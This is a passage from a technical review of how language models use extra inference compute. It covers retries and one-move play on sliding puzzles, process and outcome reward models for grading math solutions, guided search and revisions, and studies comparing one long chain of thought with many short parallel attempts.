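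### The missing fresh attempts

The repeat condition controls for the feedback message but not for the saved board. Measuring the effect of saving progress would have required another group of retries that started from the original puzzle.

Without that group, even the rise from 30% to 68% is hard to interpret. If GPT-5-Thinking had a 30% chance of solving each puzzle on any attempt, four fresh attempts would solve 76% of them. Differences in difficulty would lower that figure, but it could still be close to 68%. Success rose with the amount of feedback, which is better evidence that the messages helped this model, at least with two of the three prompts.

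Gemini's result is stronger evidence for saved progress. At a success rate of 2%, four fresh attempts would solve at most 8% of the puzzles, and Gemini solved 18%. But the 2% comes from one success in 50 puzzles. If the true rate were 5%, which is quite compatible with one success, four fresh attempts could solve up to 19%.

Some retries began from the original board, because a model that timed out or refused to answer left no moves to save. GPT-5-mini reached 18% with the chain-of-thought prompt, but it often refused or asked for clarification with that prompt, so saved progress may account for only part of its gain.

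### One move at a time, with no plan to follow

In Schepanowski and Ling's last condition, a program, rather than the model, tracked the board. Each call to the model contained the current board, a list of the legal moves and the previous move. The model had to reply with one number, the tile to slide next. The program made the move and called the model again, for up to 50 moves.

No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, Gemini in 92% of runs and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini looped less often, and 68% of its runs reached the 50-move limit. It made nearly 47 moves per puzzle on average, but these reduced the Manhattan distance by only about six.

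Schepanowski and Ling interpret this as a failure of planning, since the models no longer had to work out which moves were legal. The loops are weaker evidence for that than they seem, partly because the reported loop rates combine two cases. In the first, the model fails to follow an instruction. The prompt told it not to undo its previous move, but in one published run Llama's second move undid its first. In the second, the model obeys the instruction but still returns to an earlier board. The quickest way is to move the gap three times around a two-by-two square, which takes 12 moves. By then the model has no record of the earlier board, so it can't detect that it is about to repeat it. The program also ended a run at the first repeated board, so a model had no chance to recover from a detour.

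A perfect planner wouldn't need memory, because the best next move depends only on the current board. It could solve the puzzle on every call and report the first move. GPT-5-Thinking could sometimes find a full solution, but the set-up kept only one move, so the next call had to find a solution again. If the new solution took a different route, it could undo progress made on the old route, even though both routes were sound. GPT-5-mini's results support the planning explanation better, since it mostly avoided loops and still made little progress.

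The experiment therefore shows that these models could not reliably choose good moves from the board alone. It leaves open how they would have done with a record of visited boards or a plan carried from one call to the next. MAKER's calls had just as little memory, but each included a strategy that determined the next move.

Li and colleagues separate tracking from planning more clearly, using a newer model and a different puzzle. GPT-6.1 Terra copied 97.2% of the railway boards without error. Given a finished layout as text, it correctly predicted the board's state at four later times in 91.3% of cases. The model could read a board and follow what would happen on it, yet fewer than a quarter of its own first layouts worked. This is similar to the weakness Schepanowski and Ling suspected.

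### Single moves with a memory

In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) let a model act one move at a time with much better support. Their 102 problems came from Blocksworld, a standard planning task in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, saw the new state after each action, could look up its earlier actions and the legal next ones, and could return to the start. It solved 66.7% of the problems within three minutes each. When the same model wrote complete plans and made a fresh attempt after each failure, it solved 63.7% in the same time.

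Choosing single moves can therefore work, although Blocksworld may suit these models better than sliding tiles. The two methods differed by only three problems, with one run each, and working step by step used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. It also introduced a new kind of failure, in which Haiku stopped early because it judged the problem unsolvable. This happened in six cases, and complete plans solved four of them.

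A memory of earlier moves isn't enough if the model acts too soon. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) compared complete plans with step-by-step action on 40 solvable tasks, including Blocksworld and hospital bed management. GPT-4o had the best result in both settings, with 77.5% for complete plans and 40% for acting step by step with the full history in view. An agent could always have written a complete plan first and then carried it out, so acting step by step was never harder in principle. But the agents committed to single actions and checked the current state before only 7.3% of them.

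One illegal action ended a run, which removed most of the value of feedback. All four models were also older and had no training in long reasoning. Even so, the result fits the explanation proposed by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues that the agents began to act before they had a complete plan. The one-move format in the 8-puzzle forced the models to work in much the same way.

### Where current models stand

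The best models no longer score as low as models did in 2025. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested seven models on 4-by-4 boards, some with up to three blocked cells. The models had to write a complete solution in one reply, again without tools or feedback. The 320 main boards needed 10 to 40 moves each, and each model tried every board three times.

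Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved every board in the main set on all three tries. Their solutions were on average 8 to 13 moves longer than necessary. They also solved all 80 boards in a longer set that needed 50 or 60 moves, using 71 to 99 more moves than necessary. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved about 84% of the main set, GPT-5.6 Luna 60% and Claude Haiku 4.5 56%. On the longer boards, Luna solved 10% and Haiku 12%.

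These boards are easier than their size suggests because Cheng and Ling chose only boards with a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its goal. Random 8-puzzles often require moves that take a tile farther from its goal. The 22-move puzzle on which GPT-5-Thinking timed out started at a Manhattan distance of 14. Each move changes that distance by one, so the shortest solution has 18 moves that reduce it and 4 that increase it. The newer results show that models can now produce long, accurate move sequences in a single reply, but not how the best models would do on the original 50 puzzles.

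If a model solves every puzzle at the first attempt, feedback can only make its solutions shorter. Models still fail many of the railway puzzles, so feedback could also help them solve more. On the 200 hardest, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5% at the first attempt and 59.5% within five, with images of each failed run as feedback. GPT-6 Astra rose from 19.5% to 39.5%, and none of the other seven models got above 10%. Li and colleagues compared feedback with fresh attempts only for GPT-6.1 Terra, so it is unclear how much of the two strongest models' gains came from the images and how much from having four more attempts.

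## Mathematical solutions graded line by line

A short program can check every move of a sliding puzzle, but a person or another model has to judge a line of mathematics written in ordinary language. Researchers have therefore trained language models to grade solutions. These graders are called reward models because developers also use their scores as rewards in training. An outcome reward model scores a finished solution, while a process reward model scores each line.

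### One wrong line in four

Take the equation 2(x + 3) = 5x − 9, whose solution is x = 5, and suppose a model writes this:

```
1   2x + 6 = 5x - 9
2   6 - 9 = 3x
3   -3 = 3x
4   x = -1
```

The error is in line 2, where the left side should be 6 + 9. Lines 3 and 4 follow correctly from line 2. The scores below are invented but typical of what each grader would report.

| Grader | Report |
|---|---|
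| Answer key | Wrong |
| Outcome reward model | 0.08 for the whole solution |
| Process reward model | 0.97, 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 for the four lines |

With either of the first two reports, a search can only reject the solution and look at another. With a score for each line, it can keep line 1 and have the model write several new versions of line 2, even before the model has written lines 3 and 4. The model doesn't need the scores, because it continues from the lines the search has kept.

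To train a process reward model, developers usually give a language model an extra output that produces a score between 0 and 1 after each line, then train the whole network on labelled solutions, as *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) describes. For a label y and score s, the training minimises −(y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)), which is small when the score is close to the label.

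The labels can mean two different things. A human labeller judges whether the solution is correct so far. The cheaper method, which *MM-PRM* (2025) calls Monte Carlo estimation, has a model finish the solution many times from a given line and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If 14 of 16 continuations from line 1 end in x = 5, the label is 0.875. If only one of 16 continuations from line 2 corrects the slip and reaches x = 5, the label is 0.0625. This label measures the model's chance of reaching the right answer from that line, so a correct line that the model rarely completes successfully gets a low label, and a wrong line that it usually repairs gets a high one.

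### School mathematics: right answers from wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. The researchers used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. They counted wrong answers and also trace errors, which are solutions that reach the right answer through at least one wrong step.

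The first comparison was between a solver trained to imitate full worked solutions and one that learned only from whether its answers were right. With a majority vote over 96 attempts, their final answers were wrong about equally often, 22.3% of the time for the first and 23.5% for the second. Trace errors, which are mistakes in the reasoning, differed more, at 11.4% and 19.8%. In one solution with a trace error, the model correctly worked out how many face masks a man uses in two days, but its reasoning included the statement "there are 2 days in a day". *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes a newer measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a right answer and valid reasoning.

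Uesato and colleagues then used graders to choose among the 96 solutions from the version that had imitated worked solutions. For the process reward model, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Everything before that mistake counted as correct and everything after it as incorrect.

| Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Trace errors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
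| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two graders did about equally well, with a difference in trace errors well within the disagreement between the human raters. The outcome reward model had also learned something about whether individual steps were correct. Its scores for steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps can more easily lead to a good result.

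In early experiments, having the grader choose among candidates after every step instead of at the end raised the rate of wrong answers by 1 to 2 points.

### Choosing among 1,860 finished solutions

The next large study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), found a clear advantage for grading steps. It applied models based on GPT-4 to MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. For most of the project, the labellers saw wrong solutions that the current grader had scored highly, because these revealed the grader's errors. In a simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

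The solver wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each grader picked one solution per problem. The process reward model picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority vote. Its lead grew with the number of solutions. The process reward model scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. This slightly favours short solutions, because four steps at 0.97 each give 0.89 and ten give 0.74.

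The two graders had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a second comparison with smaller models. They trained three graders on the same solutions and varied only the labels. In place of human labellers, the large process reward model provided step labels for one grader and overall verdicts for another. The third grader's labels came from the answer key. The grader trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think the earlier study found no such advantage because it had far fewer step labels.

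The paper's solver stayed fixed and started every solution from the original problem. The scores were used only to choose among finished solutions, so the solver never received step-by-step feedback, although researchers often cite the paper in support of it. In this report's terms, the method is parallel solving with best-of-N selection and a better verifier. The study shows that training on step labels produces a better judge of whole solutions, but it did not test whether a solver does better when someone points out a mistake in one of its steps.

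### Search guided by step scores

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) used step scores while solutions were still being written. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model from before reasoning models, on the same 500 MATH problems. They first tried a grader trained on PRM800K, but even with best-of-N selection it gave high scores to wrong solutions, probably because its training solutions came from GPT-4. They therefore trained a new grader on Monte Carlo labels, using 16 solutions per question and 16 continuations per step.

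Their version of best-of-N adds up the grader's scores for all solutions with the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Beam search works line by line. With N = 16 and a beam width of 4, it goes as follows:

1. The model writes 16 versions of the first line.
2. The grader scores them, and the search keeps the best four.
3. The model writes four continuations of each, which gives 16 partial solutions again.
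4. The search repeats the scoring and pruning until the solutions are complete, for at most 40 rounds, and then chooses among their answers as in best-of-N.

A third method, lookahead search, has the model write up to k further lines before the grader scores a candidate. Snell and colleagues count it as using k + 1 times as much compute.

With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often did worse than best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worst for the amount of computation it used, although its scores should have been the most accurate. To see why, Snell and colleagues divided the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the solver got them right in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew. On the next two it consistently beat best-of-N, and on the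 hardest level no method made much progress.

They attribute this to the solver's own success rate. On an easy question, many of the sampled solutions are right and the grader usually identifies them, so a more intensive search mostly finds solutions that the grader misjudges. On a harder question, full attempts rarely succeed, and even imperfect guidance helps the solver towards solutions it would seldom have produced otherwise.

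### Revisions against parallel attempts

The second half of the study compared parallel attempts with chains of revisions. Snell and colleagues took it as established that simply asking a language model to correct itself didn't work on reasoning problems, so they fine-tuned one to revise. They sampled 64 solutions per training question and built sequences of up to four wrong solutions followed by a right one. For the last wrong solution, they chose the one whose text most resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to edit instead of starting again.

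The answers improved gradually along the chain of revisions, even past the four covered in training. But the model had seen only wrong answers in its prompts during training, and the next revision made about 38% of its correct answers wrong. Snell and colleagues therefore chose the final answer from the whole chain, by majority vote or with a grader. With the same number of answers and the same selection methods, chains of revisions narrowly beat parallel attempts by the same model.

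The best division of the budget again depended on difficulty. With a budget of 128 answers and a grader to choose among them, using the whole budget for revisions worked best on easier questions, while splitting it between several separate chains worked best on harder ones. This may be because revising improves an approach that is already nearly right, while separate attempts allow different approaches.

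| Difficulty for the solver | Beam search or best-of-N | Revisions or parallel attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | Best-of-N with large budgets | Revisions only |
| Harder | Beam search | A mixture |
| Hardest fifth | Little progress with either | Little progress with either |

Snell and colleagues picked the best method for each difficulty level, which let them match or nearly match best-of-N with up to four times less compute. With search, for example, 16 solutions did about as well as 64 from best-of-N, and with revisions, 64 beat 256. They did not count the compute used to find the difficulty level, which took 2,048 samples per question, eight times as many as the largest search used. A version that estimated difficulty from the grader's scores, without the answer key, gave similar results but needed just as many samples.

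The result for revisions also depends heavily on the fine-tuning. When Snell and colleagues trained the reviser further on its own successful chains, more revisions made its results substantially worse. Current reasoning models can revise without such training, though studies of competition problems disagree about whether revising beats making fresh attempts. The reviser in this experiment also saw its earlier answers without any verdict or step scores, so the experiment measured the value of seeing earlier work, not of feedback. Even "right" or "wrong" might have prevented many of the 38% of reversals.

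Snell and colleagues also asked when extra attempts can replace a larger model. They compared a small model with one about 14 times as large, which takes more compute to train and run. If the models write 0.16 tokens in use for each training token, the compute saved lets the small model write about 258 times as many tokens per question as the large one. At 22 tokens in use per training token, the factor is about 16. Generally, the small model with extra attempts did better on easy and medium questions or under light use, and the large model did better on hard questions or under heavy use.

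### How step scores mislead a search

In this study, the grader gave high scores to some beam search solutions that ended in repetitive lines with almost no content, and to others that were only one or two steps long. A search finds such cases because it picks the highest-scoring of many candidates. Suppose a grader gives a wrong line a high score 5% of the time. Among four wrong candidates, at least one gets a high score in 19% of cases, and among 64, in 96%. More candidates also make it more likely that at least one is right, so a larger search helps only if that benefit outweighs the added chances for error.

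Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove a version of this for graders with random errors, and show that the risk accumulates with each line. As with unchecked moves in Towers of Hanoi, one failure is enough to ruin the attempt, because the search can't recover once it has dropped every partial solution that could still succeed. Keeping several partial solutions helps, but less if they are similar, because the grader may overrate them all for the same reason. Their method therefore keeps high-scoring solutions that differ from one another. On MATH problems, with two small solvers and budgets of 16 and 64, it beat ordinary beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 points.

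Without such a remedy, guided search can generate more text than best-of-N without solving more problems. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with a process reward model of the same size on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% and the best beam search 71.9%, a difference that chance could explain, but the search methods generated considerably more text. At least one of eight attempts was right on 79.8% of problems, so the reward model failed to select some right answers that the solver had produced.

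Cinquin and colleagues found that the scores predicted the final result best near the end of a solution, with a correlation of about 0.5, compared with 0.37 ten steps earlier. The difference may not be entirely due to grading errors, since a solver can write a correct line 2 and still make a mistake in line 9. The weaker early predictions are more of a problem for search, which has to use the early scores, than for best-of-N, which can use the late ones.

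Even a good grader can miss a plausible error. The grader of Lightman and colleagues missed one in a problem where Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice puts a random ball in Bob's bag, and Bob then puts a random ball in hers. The solution counted five ways for the bags to end up with the same contents, one per colour. There are ten, because Bob then has two balls of the colour he received and can return either. Each line of the solution seems plausible, but its answer is 1/6 instead of 1/3.

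A line can also be correct without helping to solve the problem. When labellers for Lightman and colleagues chose one continuation at a time, some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress. Monte Carlo labels penalise such lines but need a lot of compute. If solutions average ten lines, the method of Snell and colleagues takes 2,560 continuations per training question, or about 31 million for 12,000 questions. Automatic labels can also be less accurate than labels from people or from language models acting as judges, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), although keeping only the labels on which several methods agree improves accuracy.

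### Step graders for reasoning models

The older labels are harder to apply to reasoning models, whose chains of thought often contain false starts that they later correct. The labelling rule of Uesato and colleagues treats a chain with a major mistake in line 2 as incorrect from there on, even if the model corrects the mistake in line 9. A search that followed such scores could discard a solution that the model was about to correct.

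The evidence on whether step graders still help is mixed, and much of it comes from solvers that are not reasoning models, including those used by Cinquin and colleagues and by Joo and Klabjan. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports more favourable results. When the search method suited the solver, the grader and the difficulty of the problem, a model with 3 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion, and one with 7 billion beat the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on two sets of competition problems. These results show how much search can improve a small model, but they don't measure how much a step grader would improve o1.

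Newer graders often reason before they judge. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls these graders generative and those that output only a number discriminative. GenPRM (2025), as *PRO-Step* (2026) describes it, writes a justification before it labels a step. Language models can also grade steps without special training. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a comparison in which models prompted to criticise each step did better than trained step graders, which mostly failed to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026) replaces the trained grader in the search with an off-the-shelf model.

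A grader that writes out its checks may not need step labels either. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a grader to think through a solution and then judge its final answer, rewarding it only for a correct verdict. The grader also gets better at judging individual steps, much as the outcome reward model in the 2022 study learned to recognise good steps. The method relies on bad steps leading to bad answers. The face-mask solution would count as right, so the grader would be rewarded for accepting it despite its error of counting two days in a day.

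Written checks could also serve as feedback. A search can drop line 2 based on its score of 0.06, but a note that the 9 should have changed sign shows the solver how to repair the line. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) describes a similar method, which repeatedly finds and revises an incorrect step instead of sampling many solutions and selecting one.

Proof checkers give more reliable verdicts. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step labels on Lean, and LeanTutor, a system it describes, checks students' proofs step by step in the same language. For the equation above, Lean would accept line 1 and reject any attempt to derive line 2 from it. But a person or program first has to translate each line into Lean, and a bad translation can make a correct line fail or a wrong one pass. A true line can also fail because the automatic prover is too weak to prove it.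 And Lean would accept a solution that repeatedly rewrote line 1 as 5x − 9 = 2x + 6 and back again, since every line would be valid.

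## Graph and number puzzles: one long chain against many short ones

Repeated attempts help only if each one has some chance of success. When every step of a problem depends on the one before, an attempt that stops too early may be no better than a guess, in which case voting among many attempts doesn't help. A longer chain of thought can still solve the problem, even without step-by-step feedback from a verifier.

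### Why written steps matter

Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all tokens in parallel but needs the output of the layer below it. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence before it produces the next token, however long the input is.

Suppose a prompt lists the links in a chain of 30 in scrambled order, such as "K leads to D", and asks where the chain starting at A ends. If each layer can follow one link, a model with ten layers can follow ten links and has to guess the rest. If it writes down the place it has reached, it can continue from there when it computes the next token. Writing down two intermediate places is enough for it to reach the end. A model that combines links in its early layers might get further without writing anything down, but the number of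 links it could follow would still be fixed, while the chain can be any length.

### Guessing at a junction

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, built a task around this limit. The model receives a list of links between numbered nodes, which form two separate networks of the same shape. It has to decide which of two target nodes is connected to the start, so a guess is right half of the time. One of their prompts has 34 nodes and 36 links, and asks whether node 0 is connected to node 10 or node 27. These are the routes in the network that contains node 0:

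```
From 0 to 2     short: 0 1 2      long: 0 8 7 6 5 4 3 2
From 2 to 10    short: 2 9 10     long: 2 16 15 14 13 12 11 10
```

Node 0 links to nodes 1 and 8, and nothing nearby shows which route is shorter. If the model's chain has room for only four moves, it can reach node 10 only by picking node 1 at the start and then, at node 2, picking node 9 over nodes 3 and 16. Picking at random, it succeeds one time in six. If it picks wrong, it stops partway along a route that looks the same in both networks and has to guess between 10 and 27. A chain with room for 15 more nodes after the start always reaches node 10, because it can go back to a junction and try another way.

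With ten such stages in a row, the shortest route has 20 moves. A chain of that length finds it by luck once in 39,366 tries, while a long chain that does a full search lists fewer than 80 nodes. Each extra stage triples the number of short chains needed but adds only eight nodes to the long chain.

### The theorems and their assumptions

Mirtaheri and colleagues prove several results of this kind, most of them for a simplified version of chain of thought. In this version, the model gets information about the network only by looking up the neighbours of one node at a time, and the length of the chain limits the number of lookups.

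The simplest network consists of two separate paths with L nodes each. A model can always find which end is connected to the start with L − 1 questions, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer, its answer is right exactly half the time. With so few questions, there is always a gap at the same place on both paths, and the model has no information about whether the paths cross over there.

Another theorem covers networks like the one above, where each stage has a short route and a long route twice its length. It assumes that the model can only explore outwards from the start. With 200 stages, a chain that asks 1.2 times as many questions as there are links in the shortest path is right at most 50.25% of the time. With twice as many questions, it can be right at least 98% of the time. To be right two thirds of the time, a majority vote over the shorter chains would need at least about 7,500 of them with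 200 stages, and more than a billion with 400.

A third result doesn't rely on the simplified picture, but it assumes a common conjecture from complexity theory, that circuits of fixed depth can't work out which nodes of a network are connected. Counting votes is a shallow calculation, so voting over many short chains doesn't make a transformer with a fixed number of layers deep enough to solve the problem. This proof covers only chains whose length stays fixed as the network grows. The other results cover longer chains, but Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that real transformers are limited to looking up neighbours.

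### Testing the theorems

To test the idea, they trained small four-layer models from scratch on networks that also had a dead end at each junction. One model learned from shortest paths, and another from whole searches that follow a route until it fails and then return to the last junction. A third learned from the path that such a search finds, without the wrong turns. With five stages, the models produced valid chains at these rates:

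| Training examples | Predicted from random guesses | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 0.13% | 0.0% |
| Path without wrong turns | 4.2% | 11.2% |
| Whole search | 100% | 100% |

The second model did better than predicted because it sometimes recovered from a wrong turn, although its training examples contained no recoveries. Extra samples from the two short-chain models helped about as much as the odds implied, even when a program picked out any valid path among them. At those odds, reaching 95% accuracy at five stages would take about 1,770 shortest-path chains.

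Different training could explain part of this gap, so Mirtaheri and colleagues also cut off the third model's searches at various lengths. For the same total number of tokens, one longer search always beat several shorter ones.

The second model was then trained further on its own successful chains, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Four rounds on three-stage networks raised its rate of valid chains from 21% to 92%. The chains grew longer as the model learned to backtrack without being shown how.

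Three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters behaved similarly on a two-stage network. They needed about 1,000 tokens to do better than chance, partly because they first described their approach, and voting over up to 64 chains helped only once the chains were that long. The test used only 32 relabelled copies of one network, but it supports the theory on models not trained for the task.

### Countdown and Sudoku

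A long chain doesn't always do better than many short ones, even on puzzles that require search. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compares long and short chains on two games. In Countdown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. To make 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22, the player can compute 96 − 78 = 18, 22 ÷ 11 = 2 and 18 − 2 = 16. In Sudoku, the player fills a 9-by-9 grid so that no digit repeats in a row, column or box. The boards in the study started with only about 20 of their 81 cells filled in.

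For each game, the researchers trained a backtracking model on complete search records and a direct model on correct solutions alone. In the example above, the search record starts with 96 − 78, then lists four combinations that end in 7, 29, 15 and 29 before reaching 22 ÷ 11. The direct model's training example for the same puzzle contained only the three correct lines. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one chain of up to 4,096 tokens, while the direct model made many separate attempts and a program checked whether any of them was right.

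The comparison gave both models the same amount of computation, which is different from giving them the same number of tokens because each new token depends on all the earlier ones in its chain. By the study's formula, one chain of 4,096 tokens from the Countdown model takes about 40% more computation than sixteen chains of 256 tokens, although the total number of tokens is the same.

On 200 new problems from each game, many short attempts won at Countdown and one long chain won at Sudoku. Qin and colleagues give three reasons for the difference:

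- **Poor examples.** The search that produced the Countdown examples solved only 57% of the games, and the backtracking model copied its mistakes. The direct model found more efficient ways to solve the puzzles, usually within ten attempts. In Sudoku, the search solved about 98% of the boards, so it was a much better teacher.
- **Too much writing.** When the training records left out one step of each search, the Countdown model solved 124 of the 200 games instead of 102, about as many as the direct model. It could evidently do that step without writing it down.
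- **Depth.** Countdown with four numbers takes three operations, while these Sudoku boards have 50 to 60 cells to fill.

Qin and colleagues tested the effect of depth by changing the games. They joined two Countdown games so that the first had to succeed before the second could start, and the direct model's lead shrank or reversed. They also gave the models Sudoku puzzles with ten more cells filled in, which reduced the backtracking model's lead, though clearly only for the larger of the two model sizes. These tests are better evidence about the effect of depth than the original comparison between the games, which differ in many other ways.

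The direct model's win at Countdown also depended on the checker. When a majority vote chose the answer instead, many attempts did about as well as one, partly because a game can have several correct solutions that split the vote.

After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the games with its full budget. That was more than the search it had learned from, and about as many as the direct model had solved before this training. The direct model improved to about 42% on its first attempt, but training for one good answer had made its attempts so similar that running more of them in parallel gained little.

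The models were tiny, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku, and the study compared two differently trained models rather than one model used in two ways. It shows what can determine which method works better, but provides little evidence about which would work better with a large general model.

### Budget forcing

Experimenters can also lengthen the chain of an existing model. A reasoning model ends its chain of thought with a special token and then writes its answer. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, which controls when the chain ends. If the model produces the token too soon, the software blocks it and adds "Wait". If the chain reaches its limit, the software inserts the token, and the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", and after a "Wait" it recounted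 and found three.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested this on s1-32B, which they made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions with worked reasoning. Budget forcing raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end-of-thinking token too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

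Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that sequential scaling works better than parallel, because a majority vote over 64 answers from the original Qwen model couldn't match s1-32B. But this compares two different models, and the original solved only 26.7% of the problems with a single attempt. In a later test, they sampled 16 solutions from s1-32B itself. A search guided by a process reward model did better than voting or longer chains. The longer chains were at a disadvantage in that test because the response exceeded the model's context window on 12 of the 30 problems.

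Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made a fairer comparison by using the same model for long chains and for many separate ones. They tested three reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the smallest solved 82.2% of problems with chains of about 385 tokens. Adding "Wait" to extend the chain raised accuracy to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, but it fell to 70.3% by about 16,000. When they spent 16,000 tokens on separate chains and took a majority vote, accuracy reached about 92%.

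Ghosal and colleagues attribute the decline to a growing spread of answers. After repeated "Waits", the same chain led to many different final answers, and they think even the early gains came from this randomness rather than better reasoning. They may be overstating the role of randomness, since the raspberry example shows that a second look can find a real mistake. School problems also rarely need thousands of tokens of steps that depend on one another. Mirtaheri and colleagues varied the length of chains that were still too short to finish, whereas Ghosal and colleagues mostly lengthened chains that had already reached an answer.

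*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) also reports that majority voting beat best-of-N and repeated revision of whole solutions on mathematics and science questions, although it ran the revisions only once.

### When longer thinking stops helping

A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes the same rise and fall in accuracy across many studies and notes that wrong answers often come with longer chains than right ones. This doesn't show that length causes the errors. When Muennighoff and colleagues sampled from s1-32B until a chain was shorter than a set limit, lower limits gave higher accuracy. They suspect that the short chains were on the right track from the start, while the long ones contained mistakes and attempts to fix them.

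That pattern can be useful even if length is only a symptom. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) divides the number of votes for each answer by the logarithm of the length of its solutions, so answers from shorter solutions count more. With 16 solutions per problem, this beat an ordinary majority vote on AIME. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) does the opposite of budget forcing by stopping the model from writing words such as "Wait" and "Hmm".

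Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, looked for the length beyond which longer chains reduce accuracy by forcing chains to between 500 and 16,000 tokens. On 60 AIME problems, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell slightly to 54.9% at 16,000. On another set of problems, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and at 7,500 for the hardest.

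The gradual levelling off is believable, but the decline at the end amounts to about half a problem. Zhou and colleagues also report that, from about 7,000 tokens on, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but these counts don't match their accuracy figures. From 8,000 tokens on, they list 18 more changes to wrong answers than to right ones, which would lower accuracy on 60 problems by 30 percentage points, yet accuracy rose slightly. The exact turning point they report is therefore doubtful.

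Problems that need many dependent steps have a different limit. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested models on puzzles where the solver must track a changing arrangement exactly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model without training in long reasoning, solved 78% of puzzles needing 10 steps, 34% of those needing 30 and under 10% of those needing more than 50. Across twelve models, accuracy fell below 50% between 19 and 31 steps.

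Guo and colleagues model the error rate as rising slightly with every step. For GPT-4o, it starts at about 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points per step, reaching about 5% at step 30. The chance of completing a chain without an error is then about 34% for 30 steps and 10% for 50. If the error rate stayed at 2%, the chance for 50 steps would be 36%. They think the error rate rises because attention gets worse at picking out the current state as the chain grows, but the change they measured accounts for only about 11% of the increase. MAKER avoided this kind of decline by starting each move with a short, fresh prompt.

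According to *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), current methods for stopping a chain of reasoning either set a token limit in advance or monitor the chain and end it early. The right limit varies with the problem, so a single limit will cut some chains short and let others continue after they reach the answer.

### Depth and number of routes

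The advantage of one long chain over many short ones depends largely on how many good choices in a row a problem requires. In the earlier example with 20 and 200 steps, fresh attempts made up for errors on the short problem but not on the long one. Countdown requires only three good choices, while a Sudoku with 55 empty cells requires many more, even though the rules force some of them. A chain that can go back and change a bad choice therefore has a large advantage on Sudoku.

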